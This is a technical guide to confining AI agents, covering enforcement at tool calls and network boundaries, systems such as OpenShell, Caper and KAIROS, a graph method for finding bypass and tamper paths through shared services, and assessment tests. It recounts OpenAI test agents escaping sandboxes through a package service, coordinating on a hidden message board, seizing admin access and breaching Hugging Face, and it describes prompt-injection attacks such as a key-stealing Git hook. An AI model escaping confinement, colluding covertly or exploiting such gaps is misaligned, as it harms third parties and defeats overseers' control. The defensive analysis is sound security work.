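The boundary does not reveal the purpose of an operation. The kernel monitor, for example, recorded no prompts or model calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a semantic gap and compares it to the one between an operating system and a web browser. The operating system can control which files the browser writes to, but only the browser can control which cookies it sends to a website. Similarly, an operator may want a rule against sharing sensitive data, but the governor receives only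 a stream of bytes going to a permitted address.

| Action | What a check on tool calls receives | What a check at the boundary receives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a pull request with a tool | The tool's name and arguments | A request to the code host, with its content if the proxy can decrypt it |
| A script sends an image to a website | The command that started the script | The destination, and the image if the proxy can decrypt it |
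| A build command deletes source files | The command's text | Each deletion and its path |
| The agent releases a virtual machine | The operation and the machine's name, if the check covers that path | A request to Azure, which the governor must know how to interpret |

### Using both levels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, such as tool gateways and egress proxies. Together they must check every security-relevant action before it happens, and the agent must have no way around them. An operator can then judge what an action means at the tool call and use the boundary to catch whatever the tool calls leave out.

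*Stop Means Stop* adds a boundary of this kind to its tool-level check. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool and the tool tries to contact an outside service, the kernel blocks the connection. The tool then fails visibly, which is much easier for the operator to discover than a silent leak. The kernel restriction applies only to network traffic, so effects that travel through shared files, local connections or shared memory need further rules.

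Wu and colleagues combine the levels differently in their system, Caper. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and records the system calls. A language model then receives the user's task, the command and a short report of what the command did. In one example, the report was 3.4 KB and the raw record was 165 KB. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

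With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the 102 dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. On SABER, a separate benchmark with 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8% for each of the six existing systems. These are large improvements, though the approver is still a model that can be wrong. Caper also can't undo anything that has left the container, so it disables the network. It would need a different method for a command meant to publish a package.

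Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes making one decision with the full context and enforcing it at four places: the network, the identity system, the machine and the data store. An action goes ahead only if every relevant place confirms that it has enforced the decision. This would prevent the common problem of each control deciding separately from partial information. But Tallam has built and measured only the decision-making core, and has not yet tested the full system with a live agent.

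The boundary can also require evidence that a tool-level check took place. Microsoft's single-use credential handles provide this evidence, because the proxy accepts a handle only while the tool call that requested it is active. A script that makes the same request on its own has no valid handle. For an operator who already has a tool gateway and a proxy, this is probably the most useful connection to build between them. Without it, the proxy has to allow everything that any approved tool might need.

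### One request through OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell, the runtime that can work with the hardware monitor Sentry, checks requests at the boundary. NVIDIA has changed where that check runs. Suppose an agent writes a Python script that asks a code host to open a pull request. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described this route:

1. The script opens a connection to the code host.
2. A proxy inside the sandbox intercepts the connection and identifies the program that opened it, in this case Python.
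3. The proxy sends the destination, the port and the program to a policy engine.
4. If no rule matches all three, the proxy blocks the connection and logs it. If a rule matches, the traffic can continue.
5. If the operator has enabled inspection for this destination, the proxy decrypts the traffic and checks each request's method and path. It can then allow the script to read issues but not to delete a branch.

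Requests to the agent's model take a separate route. The agent sends them to a reserved address, and the proxy removes any credentials the agent supplied, adds the operator's, and forwards the requests.

In this design, the proxy and the agent share a container, so the kernel has to keep them apart. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* describes four controls. The agent's processes get their own network namespace, whose only connection leads to the proxy, so a script that ignores the proxy settings still can't reach the internet. The processes run under an account without administrator rights. A filter blocks system calls that could read or change another process's memory, mount a filesystem or enter another namespace. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, limits which files the agent's processes can open.

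A later version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* calls the enforcing component a supervisor but still places it inside every sandbox. The supervisor starts first, applies the restrictions and then launches the agent as a restricted child process. This is serious protection against ordinary programs, but if the agent found a flaw in the shared kernel, it might reach the supervisor and the credentials the supervisor handles.

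By October 2026, NVIDIA described the supervisor as running "completely separate to the sandbox". According to NVIDIA's current architecture documentation, a small component beside the agent now catches the script's connection, identifies Python as the program behind it and forwards the request to the supervisor over an authenticated channel. The supervisor checks the policy, adds any credential that the policy allows, opens the real connection itself and relays the traffic. Name lookups take the same route, so the supervisor also handles the kind of message that ping could send without approval in Claude Code.

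How separate the supervisor and the agent are depends on the software that runs them. With Docker or Podman, the supervisor has its own container and the agent's container has networking turned off, but the two normally share a kernel. With a virtual machine, the supervisor is a process on the host, and the agent's machine has no network device. With Kubernetes, the supervisor has its own pod, and a network policy lets the agent's pod contact only the supervisor. An operator should check that the cluster enforces such policies, because Kubernetes accepts them even when its networking software doesn't enforce them.

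The component beside the agent makes no policy decisions and holds no service credentials, so taking it over would gain the agent little. But it does report which program made each request, so a compromised component could perhaps name the wrong one and get around a rule that lets only Python contact the code host. The supervisor would still control the destination, because it opens the connection itself. If the supervisor disconnects, the component freezes the agent. The agent resumes if the supervisor or an authorized replacement reconnects in time. Otherwise, OpenShell terminates the agent.

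NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page says the supervisor can allow a read while blocking a write through the same service, for ordinary web requests, GraphQL and the Model Context Protocol. This gives a boundary check some information it would otherwise lack about what a request does. For example, the supervisor can recognize a request to open a pull request, although it can't determine whether the user wanted one.

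Routing a forbidden request through the governor doesn't guarantee that the governor will block it. NVIDIA's security guide lists several permissive defaults. Unless the operator enables inspection for a destination, the proxy checks only the host, the port and the program, and once those pass, the script can send anything. Even with inspection enabled, the default "audit" mode logs a forbidden request and forwards it anyway. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, the sandbox reports a serious finding but still runs, without Landlock's file restrictions. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to learn what the agent needs, then switching to enforcement. Someone assessing an OpenShell system should confirm that the operator made the switch.

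### How KAIROS confines an agent

OpenShell generally decides whether to allow a request when the agent makes it. KAIROS, a system by Hempel and colleagues, runs an unmodified agent in a microVM and a monitor on the host, and it can postpone the decision.

The microVM has three mediated channels to the outside: files, the network and a terminal. A program on the host handles every operation on the user's working folder. The agent can read the folder, but its changes go into a separate staging layer, so the original stays unchanged until the monitor applies them. A firewall rule sends all network traffic to a proxy that decrypts it and can hold a request. The user's task and the agent's answer both pass through the terminal.

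This arrangement is meant to provide three guarantees, whatever the agent does and however well the monitor judges it:

- Every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

The guarantees hold only if the mediated channels are the only way out, if the host, isolation layer and monitor work correctly, and if the model provider doesn't collude with the attacker. KAIROS logs traffic to the provider but always lets it through. Hempel and colleagues argue from the design that the guarantees hold, but do not test them by attacking the microVM. They also leave out harm that comes only from the text of the agent's answer, such as bad advice that the user follows.

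### Release, refuse or defer

A monitor that can only allow or refuse has to decide as soon as the agent proposes an effect, when the start of an attack may look like ordinary work. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows a setup guide written by an attacker. The agent installs a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and the hook will try to send the user's private key to an outside address. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break legitimate setups.

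KAIROS writes the hook to the staging layer and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits, the hook runs inside the microVM and tries to send the key, and the policy blocks the request. The monitor now has much better evidence about the hook and can discard it before it reaches the user's real folder.

For each effect, the monitor goes through three questions in order:

1. Does a rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
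2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as its destination or the command it runs, come from a source that the operator trusts?
3. May the data go to that destination?

The monitor releases the effect if the answers to the second and third questions are both "yes". Otherwise it defers the effect to what Hempel and colleagues call a decision oracle, which can be a person, another policy engine or a language model. For example, the monitor releases a request that carries public data to an address in the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email.

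Deferral works differently depending on the effect. File changes stay in the staging layer. If a request would change something on an outside service, the proxy holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply so the agent can keep working. If the agent is fetching a page, it needs the real content to continue, so the oracle has to decide before the request leaves.

After a deferral, the agent's later effects may build on a file or reply that isn't final yet. The monitor therefore groups them with the deferred effect and resolves them together. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time. If the oracle refuses, the monitor discards the staged files and held requests, but it can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's context, so it notifies the agent that the effect did not happen.

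The oracle can never override a refusal by the policy. If a model acting as the oracle fails or returns an unreadable answer, the monitor treats this as a refusal.

### Testing the decisions

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on three benchmarks that hide an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated applications such as email and banking. AgentDyn has 560 attack cases and 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. AutoDojo has 389 attack cases and uses a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds until it gets past the defense.

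| Benchmark and agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, KAIROS | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended | Tasks completed without an attack, KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The small gain in completed tasks on AgentDojo probably means little, because it amounts to about two tasks and Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once. The fall in attack success is far too large to explain by variation between runs. Attack success also fell with two other agent models, from 28.3% to 1.3% and from 32.3% to 2.4%.

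Hempel and colleagues rank defenses by multiplying the share of tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack by the share of attacks that fail. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS scores 0.851 × (1 − 0.027), or 82.8%, compared with 43.8% for the undefended agent. The next best defense, at 69.2%, is Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL, which has the agent write a fixed program before it reads untrusted material, let only 0.2% of attacks succeed but completed 38.0% of tasks. An operator who cares much more about preventing attacks than about finishing tasks would rank the defenses differently.

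KAIROS's lead over Progent nearly disappears on AutoDojo, where Progent let through slightly fewer attacks (7.7%) and the combined scores were almost equal. The attacks that still worked against KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, so someone who knew the oracle and its prompt could probably succeed more often.

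Hempel and colleagues tested what deferral contributes by trying a strict configuration that refuses everything the policy would otherwise defer. On AgentDojo, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks in runs without an attack. The fixed policy therefore accounts for nearly all the measured security, while deferral and the oracle let the agent complete about twice as many tasks. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects directly, and the oracle refused only one of those it received.

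Deferral works less well when later steps depend on a held effect. Under attack on AgentDyn, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with KAIROS and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. A coding agent that works for hundreds of steps could meet many more deferrals.

KAIROS also had an easier task in the benchmarks than it would have at a real boundary. The benchmarks' tools are simulated, so no microVM mediated the calls. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor, and they wrote policies that identified which tools were reversible and which argument named the destination. A deployed monitor would instead receive a file path or a web request, so it could express fewer rules and would have to defer more. The results are good evidence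 for the decision method, but only limited evidence of how well it works with the information a microVM would provide.

### The cost of mediation

The delays given earlier for KAIROS, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request, come from tests of the real channels, not from the benchmarks. In those tests, Hempel and colleagues used 4 KB files and requests that the proxy allowed.

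In a hypothetical run, a coding agent makes 2,000 mediated file operations and 100 network requests, and spends 1,000 seconds waiting for its model. The file operations add 1.9 milliseconds each, or 3.8 seconds, and the requests add 1.2 milliseconds each, or 0.12 seconds. The total is about 3.9 seconds, or 0.4% of the time spent waiting for the model.

This calculation leaves out the oracle, which is likely to add much more delay. On AgentDojo, its calls raised the number of tokens by 17.7% in runs without an attack and by 33.6% in runs with one. If model time rose in proportion, the invented run would take another 177 seconds without any attack, about 45 times the delay from mediation. The true figure is probably lower, because the oracle mostly reads text, and models read faster than they write. An operator who wants to reduce the delay should therefore start with the policy. For example,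 a rule that marks the company's own package registry as trusted would let the monitor release routine downloads without calling the oracle.

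## Finding shared services that reopen a path

Marking a company's own package registry as trusted saves time, but it is safe only if the registry can't forward the agent's requests elsewhere, and many registries can. A package mirror, which keeps local copies of software libraries, usually downloads a missing library from the public internet when someone requests it. An agent that can use the mirror may therefore have a route to the internet that the governor treats as an internal download.

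Other shared services can also weaken the separation, even if nobody changes the governor itself. The agent and the governor may run on different machines whose administrators log in through the same identity provider. The same build system may test the agent's code and install the governor's policy. The two sides may also share a log store, a cache or a cluster controller (the software that starts and configures containers across a group of machines).

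This usually goes unnoticed because each connection has a good reason and often a different owner. One team gives the mirror internet access so it can fetch new libraries. Months later, another team gives the sandboxes access to the mirror so agents don't have to contact public registries. A reviewer would probably approve either change, since neither on its own creates a path from the agent to the internet. Nothing breaks afterwards, and the traffic on both connections is what the monitoring staff expect.

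Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended minimizing shared mechanisms because each one is a potential information path between its users. They defined complete isolation as separation into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. Two programs that use a common service are completely isolated only if the service keeps them apart. That makes the service part of the trusted computing base, though few package mirrors or log stores were built to isolate their users from each other.

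### Drawing the arrows

An operator can find these paths by drawing the system as a graph. Each component is a point, and an arrow runs from one component to another if the first can write to the second, command it or send something through it.

The arrow follows influence, which may run against the direction of the connection. A build system connects to the mirror to download a library and then runs the library's code, so there is an arrow from the mirror to the build system. Another arrow goes the other way, because the build system's request can make the mirror fetch something from the internet.

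The operator then asks three questions:

1. Remove the governor and all its arrows. Can the agent still reach an outside effect by following the arrows that are left? Any such route is a bypass path.
2. Put the governor back, but leave out the arrow for its request interface. Can the agent reach the governor's code, policy, keys or state? Any such route is a tamper path.
3. Suppose an attacker controls one component. Could the attacker both get the agent out of its confinement and change the governor? Repeat this for every component.

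A short program can answer each of the first two questions with a simple search. It starts at the agent, marks every component the agent's arrows lead to, does the same for each marked component, and stops when it finds no new ones.

The search treats every component as flawed, so some of the paths it finds work only if a service really has a flaw. It helps to note which paths work as configured, because those need fixing immediately. The others still matter when the agent is good at finding flaws, or when the service is large and old enough that somebody else will probably find one.

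### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a microVM, with a governor on the host. The system has nine components. The company treats its internal network as part of the agent's environment, so an effect counts as outside only if it reaches the code host or a service on the internet.

| Component | Its arrows lead to | Why they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Governor, package mirror, build system, log store | It proposes actions, installs libraries, runs large test suites and saves test output |
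| Governor | Code host, outside services, log store | It carries out approved actions and records its decisions |
| Package mirror | Outside services, build system | It fetches missing libraries and supplies libraries that builds run |
| Build system | Package mirror, governor | It requests libraries, and installs all the company's software, including the governor and its policy |
| Code host | Build system | It starts a build after a person merges a change |
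| Cluster controller | Agent, governor | It starts and configures both |
| Identity provider | Cluster controller | It determines who can log in as an administrator |
| Log store | None | It accepts new entries and keeps each sender's entries apart |
| Outside services | None | They are the destination |

All fifteen arrows have an ordinary justification. With the governor removed, though, the agent can still reach the internet in two ways:

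- Agent → package mirror → outside services
- Agent → build system → package mirror → outside services

With the governor back in place, the agent can reach its policy in two ways without using the request interface:

- Agent → build system → governor
- Agent → package mirror → build system → governor

In the shorter of these, a test job the agent submits might find the credentials the build system uses to install policy. The longer one requires the agent to change a library in the mirror that a later build will use.

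The log store is also shared, but it creates no path because it has no outgoing arrows and the agent can't alter the governor's entries. If the agent could alter them, its arrow to the log store would itself be a tamper path.

The search leaves out routes that start at the request interface, such as an approved pull request that changes the governor's policy. The company has to close those routes in the policy by forbidding the agent from proposing changes to the repository that holds the governor's rules.

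#### Which arrows to cut

Four arrows are worth considering, and cutting any one of them closes two of the four paths.

| Arrow to cut | Still open afterwards | What the cut costs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent → package mirror | Both paths that start with the build system | The company must load libraries into the sandbox beforehand, and the agent can't add one halfway through a task |
| Agent → build system | Both paths that start with the mirror | Tests run inside the microVM, which needs more memory and processor time |
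| Package mirror → outside services | Both tamper paths | Somebody has to import new libraries, and the agent waits for any that are missing |
| Build system → governor | Both bypass paths | The company maintains a second, smaller system to install the governor and its policy |

Cutting the agent's own access to the mirror is not enough, because the agent can still submit a test job that makes the build system fetch something from the internet through the mirror.

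Either of two pairs of cuts closes all four paths. The company can cut the agent's connections to the mirror and the build system. This is stricter, but the agent can then no longer install a library or run a large test suite. Or the company can cut the mirror's connection to the internet and the build system's connection to the governor. The second pair is probably better for a coding agent, because the agent keeps both services and most of the burden falls on the people who run them.

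Whatever replaces a missing arrow also belongs on the graph. If a scheduled job imports libraries that a person has approved, the agent has no arrow to the internet. But if the job automatically downloads anything an agent requests, the old path still exists with an extra step, and the agent could send data out in the names of the libraries it requests. Similarly, the new system for installing policy must not take its libraries from the shared mirror. *Clean Source principle* (spynetgirl) gives the general rule that a security dependency must be at least as trustworthy as whatever depends on it.

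#### Components that defeat both sides

Before the cuts, an attacker who controlled any one of five components other than the agent and the governor could defeat both the confinement and the governor. The mirror and the build system each led to the internet and to the governor, and so did the code host, because it could start a build. The cluster controller configured the agent's sandbox and the governor directly, and the identity provider could give the attacker an administrator's login to the cluster controller.

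After the cuts to the mirror and the build system, the only shared services left are the cluster controller and the identity provider. This assumes that the new system for installing policy doesn't trust whatever the code host sends it. The agent has no arrow to either service, so neither creates a path today. But anyone with one stolen administrator login could open the sandbox and rewrite the policy. To remove that risk, the company would have to run the governor on machines outside the cluster, with their own administrators and logins. A small company might reasonably decide against this and instead require a second person to approve any administrator's change to the governor.

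#### What the graph can miss

The method depends on a complete list of arrows, and large systems have many. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) defines inspectability as the share of connections a particular person can see. Someone who could see fourteen of the fifteen arrows in the example would have an inspectability of 93%, but would miss both tamper paths if the unseen arrow ran from the build system to the governor.

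Ruan and Zhang point out that the number of connections grows with the number of services times the average number of connections per service, and they consider complete human inspection infeasible when that product is far above 1,000. A company with 500 services and ten connections each would have about 5,000. Starting from the agent reduces the work, because the operator needs to inspect only the components the agent can reach. Generating the arrows from firewall rules and credential grants is also safer than relying on people's memory of the design.

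An operator cannot see the connections inside another company's service. Ruan and Zhang propose recording connections on a public ledger, but few companies would want to publish a map of their internal systems. A more practical approach is to assume that an outside supplier's service can forward anything it receives.

### The package service at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, after escaping their sandboxes through a package service. OpenAI had intended to isolate the sandboxes from one another and, for these tests, from the internet. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and said the only network access was for installing packages through an internally hosted service.

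That service was Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI used internal mirrors to reduce direct contact with public registries and to make installation more reliable, so the shared service was partly a security measure. But Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Every agent therefore had an indirect path to the internet through Artifactory.

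OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, did not run on these tests either. The network restrictions provided most of the protection that a governor would otherwise have helped provide.

#### May to July

The agents first used the service to communicate with one another, which didn't require exploiting a flaw. On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file its task needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and the service gradually became a message board. The agents posted with the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

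By May 26, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet through it. They shared the method on the message board. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the service.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats both events as warnings that the company failed to act on, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

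The June responders knew that supposedly separate agents were meeting inside a shared service and using it to get to other systems, which was most of the path. A graph of the environment would also have shown that this service was connected to the internet, making it much easier to decide whether to stop the test.

Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigated the next day, found signs that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights, and took it offline. Over July 5 and 6 they rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Rebuilding it also erased the message board, although the leaders of the response didn't yet know that the board existed or why it mattered.

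Tests resumed on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, and within a day they had a new message board. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. OpenAI linked them to the break-in on July 20 and announced the link the next day. Forlini (2026) emphasizes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the break-in.

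#### Why removing the credential wasn't enough

The shared credential only gave the agents access to Artifactory. They could communicate there because it doesn't keep its users' activity separate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the minimal permission needed to install packages was enough to leave messages. Agents could also notice one another without messages, because the cache showed which packages others had fetched.

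According to OpenAI, the agents created the new message board with requests that needed no login. If an operator removes a shared password from a service that must keep supplying packages, the operator has to identify users some other way or serve them anonymously. ToolsLib (2026), citing JFrog's release notes, reports that anonymous access to Artifactory is off by default and that JFrog advises against it in production.

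Giving each agent its own credential would have made the notes easier to trace and might have limited what each agent could do, but it wouldn't have separated the agents as long as one could read what another had left behind. The July 5 and 6 repairs fixed known weaknesses in Artifactory, but the agents could still connect to Artifactory, and Artifactory could still connect to the internet. The agents needed only another flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet through it.

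Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the new board by July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A graph with only one agent would have shown the route to the internet but not the message board. An operator who runs many agents should include at least two in the graph and check whether one can reach the other.

#### Other paths through the same service

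Artifactory also supplied software to other parts of OpenAI's research environment. From July 9, agents replaced the cached copy of a trusted container image with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If a governor had started from that image, the agents would have had a tamper path, much like the example's path from the mirror through the build system.

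On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents' access to packages and the system that watched for intruders therefore depended on the same secrets store, which is what the third question is meant to reveal. That day, the monitoring still raised the alert that started the investigation.

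### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory and then removed the service from that environment. It also required every workload there to run in a microVM and at first denied every workload outgoing network access. OpenAI also removed the private connections between the sandboxes and its web cache, a separate service through which some workloads could fetch internet content.

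OpenAI's longer-term plan, published in August, goes further. It bars higher-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except through a cached internet-access service for specific workflows. Separate controls at the sandbox and at the cluster limit what a workload can connect to, and neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company has removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active when nobody is using them.

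The most useful of these changes is a design rule that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. The rule turns the third question into a requirement engineers can check before they connect anything new.

The cached internet-access service deserves the most scrutiny because it is still shared and connected to the outside. On May 26, agents with approved access to the earlier web cache used it to create a repository on Hugging Face, so a service for fetching content also let them make changes outside. The new version needs to block such requests and prevent one workload from leaving anything for another. OpenAI's published plan doesn't show how well it does either, and Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the remedies, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

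Patching is a much weaker remedy than removing the package service's route to the internet, although operators need to do both. JFrog released fixes for the flaws that OpenAI reported and told customers who host the software themselves to upgrade. By September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of reports that attackers were exploiting another flaw in the same product. An operator who had only installed the July fixes would have been exposed again. An operator whose package service had no route to the internet would still have needed the new patch, but a compromised service could not have forwarded the agent's requests outside.

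### Alternatives to a shared service

Companies have good reasons to share services. A shared package mirror stores each library once and keeps installations working when a public registry is down. It also gives security staff a single place to block a malicious package. With one identity provider, a company can remove a departing employee's access everywhere at once. Splitting these services can make security worse if the company forgets to update one of the copies.

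Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving OpenAI's sandboxed agents access to the package service, a caching proxy, was "entirely unnecessary". He is probably right for a fixed set of test problems, because the testers can find out which libraries the problems need and load them beforehand. His argument is less convincing for a coding agent that works on unfamiliar projects, since nobody knows in advance what it will have to install.

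An operator who does need the service can replace the shared version in three main ways.

| Alternative | What it separates | What it can leave open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: one copy for agents and another for the build system and governor | The agents from the code that the governor's side installs | The agents still share a copy, which may reach the internet | Two services to configure and patch |
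| Read-only: a fixed snapshot that fetches and records nothing | The agents from the internet and from one another | Anything harmful already in the snapshot | New libraries and urgent fixes wait for the next snapshot |
| Per-agent: a fresh copy that the operator deletes after each run | The agents from one another, and each run from earlier ones | Each copy may still reach the internet | Memory, storage and start-up time for every agent |

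Duplicating the mirror in the worked example would close only one of the four paths, the one that runs from the agent through the mirror and the build system to the governor. The agents' copy would still fetch from the internet, and so would the build system's copy when a test job requested it. Duplicates also run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy can exploit it in any other copy they can reach. At OpenAI, agents were exchanging messages on a second Artifactory instance by June 17. It was a separate server, but agents could reach it too.

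A read-only snapshot would close three of the four paths, because the agent couldn't use it to send anything out or to change a library that the build system runs. The direct route through the build system to the governor would remain.

A shared service must not change in response to requests, or it can reopen a path between agents. A package mirror that fetches and saves whatever users ask for changes with each new request, so permission to install packages from it is not purely read access. Even a public list of recent downloads would let one agent leave a signal for another. The simplest safe version is a disk image that each sandbox mounts without write permission, because it leaves no package server for the agent to attack. Shared hardware can still leak a little information through timing, as it does in shared model serving.

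A snapshot can also take up little storage. Copying 40 GB of libraries for each of 100 agents would take 4 TB, but if the agents run on ten machines and those on the same machine mount one copy, the total is 400 GB. Delay is the larger drawback. With a nightly import, an agent that needs a missing library could wait most of a day, and a security fix could arrive just as late. An operator can shorten the wait by letting a person start an import at any time, but that person would be interrupted more often.

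Per-agent copies make the most sense for services the agent has to write to, such as a test database or a build cache. Deleting the copy after the run matters as much as creating it. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in openly readable parts of Artifactory's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. A fresh copy for each run would have contained nothing from the earlier one. Starting a copy of a large service for every short task may be impractical, and one copy per project or customer is then a reasonable compromise.

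Build systems need a different split, in which a fresh worker with no credentials can run the agent's tests while a separate system that never runs the agent's code installs policy. This costs less than duplicating the whole build system, because policy changes are much less frequent than test runs.

Identity providers and cluster controllers are harder to separate because a company can't make them read-only, and a second copy needs staff who know how to run it. Separate administrator accounts for the governor cost little and protect it if an ordinary employee's login is stolen, but they don't help if someone takes over the identity provider itself. Running a second identity provider and cluster controller is justified mainly where the agents are skilled at breaking into computers or can cause serious damage outside the company.

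OpenAI's experience suggests that making these changes late is expensive. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. In mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI said the overall cost and delay to its research were great. Some of that expense came from the monitoring and the scale of OpenAI's work, so a company with a few coding agents would spend far less. It would still probably find it easier to give a new sandbox a package snapshot than to take a live mirror away from engineers who depend on it.

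## Testing the separation and keeping it

OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated", although a package service connected it to the internet. An assessor judging a similar claim needs documents that describe the system as it runs now, and a copy of the system to check them against. The tests can be ordinary, but much of the work is ruling out passes that happen for the wrong reason.

### Evidence to request

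The operator should supply five things before any testing starts:

- A component diagram that covers the agent, the governor and everything either one depends on, including build systems, login services and backups. The assessor can search it for tamper and bypass paths with the graph method.
- The permissions of every account that the agent's code can run under, exported from the system itself. A description of what each role is for isn't enough, because people often add permissions later.
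- The network rules in force, and evidence that something enforces them. NIST, in its catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, notes that a network has more access points while it runs both the older and newer internet protocols (IPv4 and IPv6), so the assessor should ask for both sets of rules.
- An owner for every key, with a list of who can use it, who can replace it and where the operator stores it. This includes the keys that sign policies and log entries, not only service credentials.
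- The failure behavior of each component when it stops, slows down, fills its disk or receives an invalid policy.

Failure behavior can differ within one product. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell falls back to a restrictive default if a policy file it loads from disk is invalid. But for Landlock, the kernel feature that limits file access, the operator chooses between "best_effort" and "hard_requirement". The assessor needs to know which one the operator chose. If the operator claims that the sandbox refuses to run without Landlock, the assessor should confirm it.

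The assessor also needs to tie the results to a particular configuration. NVIDIA says operators can retrieve the exact policy an OpenShell sandbox is using, along with its hash and revision history. Comparing the hash before and after the tests confirms that they ran against the approved policy.

### The five review questions

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent team now asks five questions when it reviews a design. In slightly shortened form, they are:

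1. Can the agent read, change or get around the machinery that supplies its tools, identity, policy and credentials?
2. Is there another tool or execution path that produces the same effect without the intended control?
3. By which paths can sensitive data enter the agent's environment or leave the system?
4. Can the platform trace every consequential effect to the person who asked for it, the authority it used, the evidence for it, and the data and systems it touched?
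5. Does an operation reliably stop being autonomous when its evidence is missing, out of date or ambiguous?

Microsoft treats a "no" to any of these questions as a sign that the agent isn't properly guarded. That works for questions 4 and 5, but "no" is the safe answer to questions 1 and 2, and question 3 asks for a list, so the assessor should write down the expected answers beforehand.

Question 1 covers reading as well as writing because the Azure agent rebuilt a login procedure from source code it had only read. For question 2, it's best to start from effects. For example, the assessor might list every tool, command and web request that could delete a branch, and check each one.

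Question 4 also works better when the assessor starts from the changes themselves. The assessor can pick ten recent changes on the code host and ask the operator to trace each one back to a request and a decision. Starting from the governor's log would miss any change that never reached the governor.

Question 5 needs its own test. The Azure agent released a virtual machine after the logging service failed partway through its safety checks. An assessor can switch off the same kind of service after the third of five checks. The system passes if the request goes to a person and the machine keeps running.

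### Acceptance tests

The assessor needs one permitted effect, such as opening a pull request in an empty repository, and one forbidden effect, such as a request to a web server that the assessor controls. The assessor should check for both at the destination, because the governor's log can't show an effect that bypassed the governor. Before each test, the assessor should confirm that the permitted effect works, because a system disconnected from the network would pass every test for blocked traffic.

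| Test | What the assessor does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the governor | Stops its process during a run, then repeats the test with the process frozen | No effect reaches its destination by any route, and the governor's counts are intact after a restart |
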